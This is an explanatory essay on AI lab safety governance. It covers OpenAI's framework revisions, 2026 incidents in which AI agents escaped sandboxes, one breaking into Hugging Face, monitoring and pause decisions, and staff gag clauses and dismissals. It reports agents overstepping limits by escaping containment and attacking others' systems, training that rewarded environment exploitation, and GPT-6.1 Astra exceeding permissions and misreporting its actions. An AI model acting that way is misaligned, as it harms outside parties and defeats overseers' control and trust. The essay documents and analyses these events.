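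Fortune (2025) reported that the revision split safety experts, some of whom praised OpenAI for publishing it voluntarily. According to Fortune, OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk" but would now consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The change is smaller than this comparison suggests, because OpenAI also changed what it measures. It used to repeat its capability tests on the model with safeguards in place, but now rates capability without safeguards and assesses the safeguards separately. A model now rated "High" may therefore have passed under the old rule.

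The clause about rivals lets OpenAI loosen its own requirements, within limits, if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

The clause has a sensible rationale, since strict limits on OpenAI's version of a dangerous capability protect fewer people once that capability is freely available elsewhere. But OpenAI judges whether the conditions hold, and each time its least careful competitor lowers its safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own to just above the new level. When OpenAI released its first Critical model in 2026, it claimed that its safeguards were sufficient without relying on the clause.

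OpenAI covers its legal duties, including those under the EU's AI Act, in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. That document describes the Preparedness Framework as OpenAI's own approach, which can go beyond what the law requires. OpenAI can therefore rewrite the Preparedness Framework at any time.

### The warnings before Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill escaped their sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and reached the internet. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

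People at OpenAI had known for weeks that such escapes were possible. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, an internal team saw models reaching the internet from their sandbox in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted the company to suspicious activity, but the evaluation continued. OpenAI disclosed both warnings in a technical report on 26 August. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also got into other companies' environments, including one belonging to a customer of the cloud provider Modal Labs.

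This looks like the early stage of Vaughan's normalisation of deviance, with an escape that harmed nobody playing the role that O-ring erosion played before the Challenger disaster. Alternatively, nobody stopped the evaluation because the people who saw the warnings may have lacked the authority to do so, or may not have known whose job it was. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment, so the company had accidentally encouraged the behaviour it needed to detect.

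OpenAI had stronger safeguards on its products than on its own experiments. It acknowledged that before July it had not monitored all the training and test runs in which models used tools, concentrating instead on those it considered riskiest. Its later tests suggested that the safeguards on its commercial products at the time would have prevented the breach. The framework also focuses on deployment. It requires the full set of safeguards during development only for a Critical model, and requires protection against a High model's own misbehaviour only when OpenAI deploys the model internally on a large scale.

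OpenAI brought in outside investigators, which it announced in July (OpenAI, 2026). Two employees of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reproduces their report, which opens by stating that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. The investigators had more access than outsiders usually get, but they concentrated on how the agents behaved between 7 and 13 July. OpenAI's own report is still the main evidence on why people at the company let the evaluation continue after the June alert.

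Others were asking too. Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in August to demand more detail, and Alabama's issued a subpoena, CyberScoop reported.

That same month the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July and divided its work among senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied this. A spokesperson said that the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the two accounts agree on the arrangement but differ over whether it still amounts to a team. Constantin is concerned that no single group now has an overview of the work. The 2023 framework assigned duties to the team by name, but the 2025 version does not mention the team, so OpenAI broke no written promise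 by reorganising it.

### The August pause and the first Critical model

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company had reached this conclusion the night before, based on internal tests and expert assessments.

Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described the work the company had stopped. Right after the breach, OpenAI had shut down research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with access to the internet, and had checked each workload before letting it resume. It had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on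 hold, as were many other workloads that did not yet meet its new security rules.

OpenAI also changed who could stop an experiment. Under the new monitoring system, automated detectors scan a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. In June, by contrast, the evaluation had continued after an alert arrived.

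OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power used by the model runs it covers. The monitoring is a condition of running the most capable models at all, so this computing power is much harder to cut quietly than the 20 per cent once promised to the Superalignment team.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model to cross the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, and that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later (*Safety overview*, 2026). At first, only a small group of testers would get its most advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI also warned customers that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

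It is debatable whether OpenAI followed its own framework here. In 2025 it wrote that it expected to update the document before any of its models became Critical. On 18 August it still described an update as forthcoming, and two weeks later it judged Astra by the April 2025 thresholds. OpenAI had not promised the update, but the 2025 version needed one because it contained no detailed safeguards for Critical models. Compliance with the instruction to halt development until such safeguards existed is harder to assess. OpenAI stopped a good deal of work, but some Astra training continued under stricter controls. The company could argue that its August announcements supplied the missing safeguards, though a critic could answer that it wrote the standard and passed it within the same month.

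The evidence for release came largely from OpenAI. It built a test from the hardest tasks in the July evaluation and added tempting opportunities to attack the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, took those opportunities in 56 per cent of runs without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date, meaning the one that most reliably acts as people intend. But in simulations by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks through the software supply chain, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The two tests measured different things, so both results can be right, but the institute's result is a reason not to rely on the company's tests alone.

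Neither *Pacing model development* nor *Path to Astra* mentions the Safety Advisory Group or the board's committee. Readers cannot tell from them who proposed or opposed the pause, or whether anyone advised against the release.

### September: another pause and a cancelled launch

On 20 September an agent in training, meant to have no internet access, exploited a misconfigured network service and reached a public chatbot. The new monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Yet Mint reports that the training run did not stop until about two and a half hours after the alert. If this counted as a breach of a critical boundary, as an escape to the internet surely should, staff took far longer to stop the run than the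 half-hour OpenAI had announced in August.

OpenAI disclosed the escape on 25 September and stopped training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. This pause was broader than the one in August and lasted 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, the Chinese technology site IT之家's summary of a later OpenAI post. The company has since built a system, Control Room, that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order, although the delay in September seems to have been in giving the order.

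OpenAI kept selling models during the pause. It added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to its range that same week, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*.

Then, on 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was meant to handle long tasks with little supervision. In internal tests, it sometimes exceeded its permissions without checking back, and it did not always tell users accurately what it had done. It was more deceptive than its predecessor, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). Jain said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" and described a trade-off. OpenAI had wanted a model that would not give up when a task became difficult, but greater persistence can also lead a model to exceed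 its limits.

The news that OpenAI was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra came the day before the company's annual developer conference. OpenAI's own staff had found faults in the model's behaviour, and the company had promised after the sycophancy episode to hold back models for such faults. GPT-6.1 Astra was not the model that had escaped on 20 September, and it had done no known harm to anyone outside the company.

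### Safety culture, or a company that reacts to failure

OpenAI presents the pauses as its safety culture in practice. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, it wrote that it was pacing both the development and the release of its models, and that its stricter requirements slowed it down but gave it more confidence to proceed. Its global affairs newsletter called the August measures "what responsible frontier development requires". According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report on OpenAI's proposals for shared limits, the company also says that the September pause made it lose ground to competitors when it could not know whether they applied comparable standards.

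Some of that cost was surely real. In August, The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* quoted Axios reporters as writing that OpenAI was the one to "blink first", days after Anthropic argued that it had no need to slow down.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, draws the opposite conclusion from the same events, and in November the state sued OpenAI. Bonta alleges that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and that the cause was an internal culture that puts growth and rapid development above safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

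The order of events mostly supports Bonta. OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic update after the public had used it. It secured its research computers after agents had broken out of them, and it stopped tool use across its most capable models after another agent had reached the internet. The testers in 2025, the team that saw the escapes in May and the monitoring tool in June all gave warnings in time, but the work went ahead on each occasion. Until August 2026, nobody at OpenAI was obliged to stop work in response to such warnings.

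Some decisions don't fit this pattern. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes how the company suspended internal access to a model built for long tasks after it misbehaved in ways that no test had predicted. Staff wrote new tests and added monitoring before restoring limited access. OpenAI took this as support for iterative deployment, its policy of releasing models in steps and fixing problems as they appear. The warning about Astra on 7 August was also based on test results rather than on damage.

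GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence for OpenAI's account, because the company gave up a planned launch without being forced to by an accident. But the choice was easier than it would have been a year earlier. OpenAI was in the middle of a pause, state attorneys general were demanding answers, and it was heading towards a stock market listing. A scandal over a model that its own tests had shown to be deceptive could have hurt the company far more than a delay.

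OpenAI most plausibly reacted to failure and then learnt something from it. Since July 2026 it has stopped work sooner than before, made larger sacrifices, and given the staff who answer alerts a duty to intervene. Learning this way is no disgrace, since the nuclear industry also developed its idea of safety culture after an accident. But a few months in which prosecutors, journalists and prospective investors were all watching are too short to show whether the habit will last when there is less scrutiny.

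The formal power to refuse has changed less. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* stated that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. A safety case is a detailed, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls it an aspiration for now. Its November post requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before it reaches customers. But OpenAI wrote only that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, and under the 2025 framework the chief executive is still the final decision-maker below the board.

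Outside evaluators could help show whether these reviews ever stop anything. On 12 September Altman pledged to match an Anthropic promise to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. Two months later OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the assessment, they can see unreleased models, training data and monitoring records. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the terms fall well short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, made the same complaint in an NPR report carried by Head Topics, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. She said that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI answered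 that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

Apollo's terms show that OpenAI still controls some of what its staff can tell outsiders. If employees who are not on an approved list approach Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

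## What employees may say: exit agreements, resignations and dismissals

OpenAI's limits on Apollo's conversations with its staff raise the wider question of what AI companies let their own employees say, and to whom. Employees often notice a problem before anyone else, as OpenAI's testers did with the sycophantic update to GPT-4o.

A warning helps only if somebody gives it and somebody with authority listens. Morton Thiokol's engineers warned against Challenger's last launch the evening before, but it went ahead. If people expect to lose their jobs or savings for speaking up, managers hear no warnings and may assume that all is well. Employees also have influence that outside critics lack. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that AI companies fear their staff concluding that they work for "the bad guys", because the companies would then struggle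 to keep and hire talented people.

Companies also have legitimate secrets. The design of a leading model is worth a great deal to competitors and hostile states, so letting staff disclose anything would create a different safety risk. It is difficult to protect such secrets without also suppressing criticism.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI used to pay its staff partly in profit participation units, which gave them a share of the company's future profits. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company and to keep the agreement itself secret. Anyone who did not sign within sixty days could lose all their vested units, meaning those they had already earned. Even those who signed had reason to stay quiet, because they could sell their units only at annual events from which OpenAI could exclude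 them.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left that April, refused to sign. He said the units he expected to lose made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth.

Altman replied on 18 May that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he had not known about the clause but should have, and that he was embarrassed. Four days later Vox published company documents that cast doubt on his claim not to have known. Altman had signed papers in April 2023 that gave OpenAI the power to cancel units, and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed a termination letter setting the sixty-day deadline. Kwon said his team had noticed the problem about a month before it became public.

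Altman's signature does not prove that he lied, because chief executives sign many documents they have not read closely. But lawyers drafted these terms and personnel staff presented them to one departing employee after another, apparently without anyone asking whether they were consistent with the company's charter, which declares a duty to humanity.

OpenAI then dropped the clause from its standard exit papers and told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units. It also released them from their promises not to criticise the company, unless the promise was mutual. OpenAI made these changes within about a week, but only after the terms had become a scandal. *OpenAI exodus*, a commentary from that May, describes the departures of safety staff as part of a longstanding pattern. Some of those who left quietly may have been protecting their savings.

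### The Right to Warn letter and Anthropic's correction

On 4 June 2024 a group of current and former AI company employees published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven of the thirteen signatories were from OpenAI and two were from Google DeepMind, according to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* About half withheld their names. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports that the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

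The letter, reprinted in VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety call for right to warn*, asked companies to stop using contracts or the threat of lost pay to prevent criticism about risks. It also asked for an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and for a culture of open criticism in which staff still protect trade secrets. Its most controversial request was that companies not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. Employees would have to decide for themselves whether those channels had failed, and a company could reasonably fear that some would judge badly.

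Platformer complained that the letter's signatories accused OpenAI of recklessness but gave few details. The lack of detail weakens the letter as evidence about OpenAI's conduct, but the signatories were arguing that confidentiality agreements prevented them from giving more.

Anthropic had used a milder version of OpenAI's clause. In July 2024, after a discussion on the forum LessWrong, its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some severance agreements had included non-disparagement terms. He wrote that their routine use conflicted with Anthropic's mission and that the company had been removing them since 1 June. He added that people who had already signed were free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the terms against anyone raising safety concerns.

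Severance pay is extra money that a departing employee can turn down, whereas OpenAI had threatened to take back pay that people had already earned. Even so, Anthropic started removing its clauses only two weeks after Vox's first article, which suggests that OpenAI's embarrassment prompted it to act. Anthropic then made the change harder to reverse quietly by promising, in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, that no non-disparagement clause would stop anyone from raising safety concerns publicly or disclosing that the clause existed.

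### Google DeepMind's lifetime clause

Google DeepMind kept a similar clause in British contracts for more than two years after the OpenAI scandal. On 21 October 2026, Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London who had resigned over Google's military work, told the BBC that in principle she could not criticise Google for the rest of her life. The same day, Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had also resigned, posted the clause from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024. According to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, he had objected to it in a formal disclosure in September, but nothing had changed.

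Current employees then checked their own contracts, and some found the same wording. Dozens discussed it on an internal messaging platform, where some posted an emoji reading "1984".

Google responded by removing the post-employment part of the clause from new hires' contracts, a spokesperson announced on 3 November. Current employees still have the old clause in their contracts, but a Google executive told them on 30 October that the company would not enforce it against people who leave. Neither change gives anyone a new right to criticise Google while still working there. Employees want Google to amend existing contracts as well, but the company has not said whether it will.

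The executive's assurance offers some protection, because Google would look terrible if it sued a former researcher after giving it. But the assurance is only an internal message, whereas OpenAI formally released most of its former employees in 2024. If Google does not intend to enforce the clause, it would lose nothing by deleting it. One employee said that if Google could not enforce the ban, then its purpose was "to basically intimidate people". Google replied that it has "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility", as quoted in NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*.

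### What the law protects

British law already overrides part of Google's clause. Section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any term in a worker's agreement that would prevent a "protected disclosure". To make one, the worker must disclose information and reasonably believe both that doing so is in the public interest and that the information tends to show a failure of a kind listed in the Act, such as a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a danger to health and safety.

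The Act sets stricter conditions for telling the public than for telling an employer. The worker must reasonably believe the information is substantially true, and must not be acting for personal gain. In most cases she must also have told her employer already, or have good reason to expect retaliation or the destruction of evidence. A researcher who reveals that a company hid a dangerous test result might well meet these conditions. But one who says Google should not work with armies is mainly expressing an opinion, which the Act may not cover, so her contract could still restrict what she says.

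A general law in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, has long protected workers who report suspected lawbreaking to the authorities or their managers. The Right to Warn letter argued that such laws are too narrow for AI because many of the risks that worry researchers come from legal activities.

California partly closed this gap with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. The Act forbids frontier developers from silencing or punishing certain employees who report a breach of it. It also protects those employees if they report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Large developers must also give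 these employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally.

SB 53's whistleblower provisions protect only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report to California's attorney general, to federal authorities, or to people inside the company who have authority over them or the power to investigate. The provisions do not cover disclosures to journalists or to independent safety groups such as METR, so employees who want to speak to them depend mostly on what their company allows.

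### The resignations of 2026

Several researchers resigned from OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 and immediately criticised the companies in public. The exit agreements of early 2024 would have made that criticism costly.

Zoë Hitzig, an economist, left OpenAI in February as the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. She wrote in the *New York Times* that people had told the chatbot about their illnesses, relationships and beliefs, and that she feared OpenAI would face growing pressure to exploit what they had confided. She did not consider advertising wrong in itself. OpenAI said that advertisements would not influence ChatGPT's answers and that advertisers would not see users' conversations. Hitzig was warning about the future effects of a business model, so her resignation is better evidence about the company's incentives than about any broken promise.

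Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned the same week. He wrote that the world was in peril from a set of connected crises, including AI, and that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was, for himself and for the organisation, to let values govern actions. This comes close to describing the gap between stated and practised values, and he had been well placed to see it. But he named no decision that Anthropic had got wrong, so outsiders have no specific case to check.

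Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in early September had much more effect. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*, he said he did not want to take part in a race to build self-improving AI, which he warned could spiral out of control. METR's report on the Hugging Face breach had alarmed him a few days earlier. He objected to the race as a whole, so we can infer little from his case about whether Anthropic treats staff objections worse than other labs do.

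### Pacing the Frontier

Far more people objected without resigning. In July, after the Hugging Face breach, staff at leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", calling for slower development of the most advanced AI so that safety research could keep up. Jasmine Wang, an OpenAI safety researcher who had coined the term "pacing", later put the number of signatories at 1,386 and guessed that this was about 8 to 10 per cent of all employees at frontier labs (quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*). Of the signatories, 394 worked at OpenAI (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*).

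The signatories chose to sign, so they are not a representative sample of opinion at the labs. Some colleagues will have disagreed with the letter, and others may have agreed but kept quiet. Even so, several hundred OpenAI employees felt able to ask publicly for something that could slow down their employer.

While still at OpenAI, Tomek Korbak wrote on X that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy to be allowed to say so. His colleague Mikita Balesni wrote that he thought AI more than 10 per cent likely to kill all humans. Anthropic's staff could also criticise their company publicly without leaving. Allowing this counts in both companies' favour, since many large firms would discipline an employee for much less. The criticism also seems to have had some influence, because the leaders of both companies endorsed "pacing" in September, after Coxon's resignation.

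### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October OpenAI dismissed Wang, Korbak and Balesni, who all worked on safety or alignment. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Balesni was also involved in that investigation. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases.

They had also been trying to preserve "monitorability". Many current models write out their reasoning step by step before they answer, and people or other software can check it for signs of bad intentions. Researchers fear that new designs will let models do more of this reasoning internally, where nobody can read it. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, wrote a proposal for companies to avoid such designs, and by August Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar one. Balesni said he had discussed it with a board member and a senior executive,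 and had shared it with Greenblatt, with permission and without company secrets.

On 1 September the technology site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but made less of its reasoning visible. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the report "confused". OpenAI nevertheless opened a leak inquiry within weeks, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times.

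Security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni said the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the messages the two had exchanged on Signal, an encrypted messaging app that can delete messages automatically. Some of the researchers had turned this feature on. About a week later, OpenAI summoned the three to separate meetings at 2 p.m. on the same day and dismissed them.

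The researchers say they received different explanations, and nothing in writing. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Balesni was told he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, and Korbak that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. Both also say OpenAI's leaders cited the disappearing messages. Wang was told she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her this access for recruiting and had ignored her request to remove it. When she later opened a sensitive message by mistake, she told the executive within minutes.

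The following week they published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They denied being the source of The Information's article, which they said had damaged their own work, and denied dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They said that OpenAI was writing the rules for the Hugging Face investigation while it was under way, so conduct that had been normal one month seemed to be grounds for dismissal the next. They urged OpenAI to bring in outside evaluators as promised, keep its models monitorable, and state clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups.

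OpenAI replied on 9 October that the three had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information". Its statement, reprinted by Financial Express, also mentions "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". OpenAI insisted it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and that it forgives mistakes made in good faith. It agreed that monitorability needed an industry-wide commitment and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She said of Wang that the company had no problem with the access itself.

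OpenAI has not said what information the researchers mishandled, who received it, or what the further breach of trust was. It also has not publicly identified the source of The Information's article, and Greenblatt denies leaking anything to the site. The researchers had heard rumours about a shared board-level memo, but said nobody at OpenAI had ever raised it with them. OpenAI explained that it generally keeps employment matters private. This is a normal policy and sometimes protects the people involved, but the researchers had asked OpenAI to tell them its specific concerns directly.

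Wiblin thinks the official reasons were probably a pretext, because they were weak and differed from person to person even though the meetings were simultaneous. This is suggestive, but an inquiry that begins with one leak can easily uncover separate breaches by several people, and security staff often hold such meetings at the same time so that nobody can delete evidence. OpenAI had also tolerated blunt public criticism from these researchers. It signed an agreement with METR in November, although the researchers had feared that it would use their dismissal as an excuse to end that relationship.

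Nobody outside OpenAI can tell from the public evidence whether it punished three people for their views on safety or dismissed them for a serious breach of confidentiality. The effect on their colleagues is easier to judge. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise concerns. He is not a neutral witness, but the fear would be reasonable, since those who remain do not know what conduct the three were dismissed for. OpenAI could have reduced that fear by publishing clear rules. Anthropic took this approach when it gave METR's staff access similar to that of its own employees. It told employees to share information with METR except in certain categories, such as model architectures.

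### An earlier case, and questions from Congress

In April 2024, OpenAI had dismissed two other researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks. Both had worked on the Superalignment team, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*, and it was not clear at the time what information OpenAI accused them of leaking.

thezvi's *OpenAI #8* discusses a podcast from that June on which Aschenbrenner gave his version. He said he had shown three outside researchers a brainstorming document about preparing for advanced AI, after removing anything sensitive, and that colleagues often sought feedback this way. He had earlier sent the board a memo warning that OpenAI's defences against theft by foreign states were inadequate, and he said the company cited this memo when it dismissed him. OpenAI denied that the concerns he raised had led to his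 dismissal.

In both episodes, researchers had criticised OpenAI's handling of risk, and the company accused them of being careless with secrets. They answered that they had removed the sensitive parts and followed normal practice. The five dismissals over two and a half years suggest that OpenAI had still not made clear, after the first dispute, what its safety researchers may discuss with people outside the company. They do not prove that OpenAI gets rid of critics, especially since hundreds of others have signed a public letter and kept their jobs.

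On 29 October 2026, twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman about the latest dismissals. They asked what the three employees had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. They also wanted him to promise not to fire employees who share safety information.

In the same letter, the lawmakers cited a *New York Times* report that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. If so, employees could raise the concern freely, but managers put the schedule first. OpenAI did not mention these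 warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Casar on 31 August.

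## Anthropic's promise to pause, and its removal in 2026

Anthropic tried to decide in advance when a safety warning should hold up its work, whereas managers at OpenAI decided case by case. In September 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards were not ready for them. It removed this promise from its safety framework in February 2026.

### Mission, trustees and founders

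Anthropic is known for hiring people who believe in its mission, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects this to influence other companies too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always take more interest in the practice afterwards, and he calls this a "Race to the Top".

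Zvi Mowshowitz, in his blog commentary *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, mostly likes the idea but cautions that Anthropic looks for cultural fit, so an applicant has a reason to praise its practices whether or not they influenced her decision. The same doubt applies to anything Anthropic's staff say about its culture. A company that selects people for a belief will find the belief widely shared, and Schein warned that members confirm such beliefs mainly by agreeing with one another.

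Anthropic also has a legal structure meant to protect its mission from investors. It is a public benefit corporation, as OpenAI's for-profit arm has been since 2025, and it has a separate body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026, before selling shares to the public, sets out the Trust's powers. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the Trust is meant to have five independent trustees and holds a single special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the company's directors. The trustees can't dismiss Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, but they can replace most of the directors who could.

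The Trust's board majority is not fully secure. The Trust elects three of the seven directors by itself. Shareholders elect another three, and Anthropic's seven co-founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes in those elections. The Trust nominates the seventh director, but HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that nobody can appoint or remove that person without the consent of a board committee that the founders are expected to control. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Amodei's sister Daniela, the company's president, will sit on that committee. In a serious dispute, the founders could therefore block the Trust's candidate for the deciding seat. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

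This makes a repeat of OpenAI's November 2023 crisis much less likely, which is an advantage if the founders are the best people to protect Anthropic's mission. But the Trust may not be able to check the founders if that becomes necessary.

The founders have also promised to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, and Anthropic warns investors that its mission could lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly.

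### The policy of 2023

The first version of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the levels laboratories use for handling dangerous germs. Models at the time were at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping people make biological weapons, or if it showed early signs of being able to act autonomously.

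Each level required its own safeguards. Some protected the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft, and others limited what users could do with the model. Anthropic promised to test its models at regular intervals during training so that it would notice when one was approaching the next level.

The policy required Anthropic to pause if a model was about to reach a level that required safeguards the company could not yet provide. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the later rewrite, describes this as a commitment to pause both development and deployment. Under the policy, the pause applied "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with the safety procedures. Anthropic also had to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer to ensure it followed the policy.

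The promise covered training as well as release, which made it stricter than most. It also did not depend on what anyone else did. However, Anthropic kept the right to revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. Many readers overlooked this and thought that the company could not back out.

### Nine versions

Anthropic published three revisions in the next two years, and all of them kept the pause. Version 2.0, of October 2024, separated the capability thresholds from the safeguards that each one required. Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as an employee with privileged access who steals the weights. Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. The change was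 small and Anthropic disclosed it, but it came just before the company first had to meet the standard.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite. Its table of contents opens with "Our Recommendations for Industry-Wide Safety", which are measures that Anthropic thinks all developers should take, followed by Anthropic's own duties. Anthropic must publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap that sets out its goals, and Risk Reports on the dangers of its models. Outside experts review some of these reports.

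Anthropic replaced its promise to pause with a conditional one, set out in an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". It now commits to holding back a dangerous model only if it has a significant lead over its rivals. OpenAI's framework has a broadly similar clause about rivals.

Anthropic has since revised the policy four more times, most recently on 8 July, according to the policy's changelog. That makes five versions in under five months, after four in the previous two and a half years. To its credit, Anthropic lists the old versions on its website, many with a marked-up comparison to the one before. Version 3.0 has no such comparison, probably because too little of the old text was left.

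### Learning or retreat

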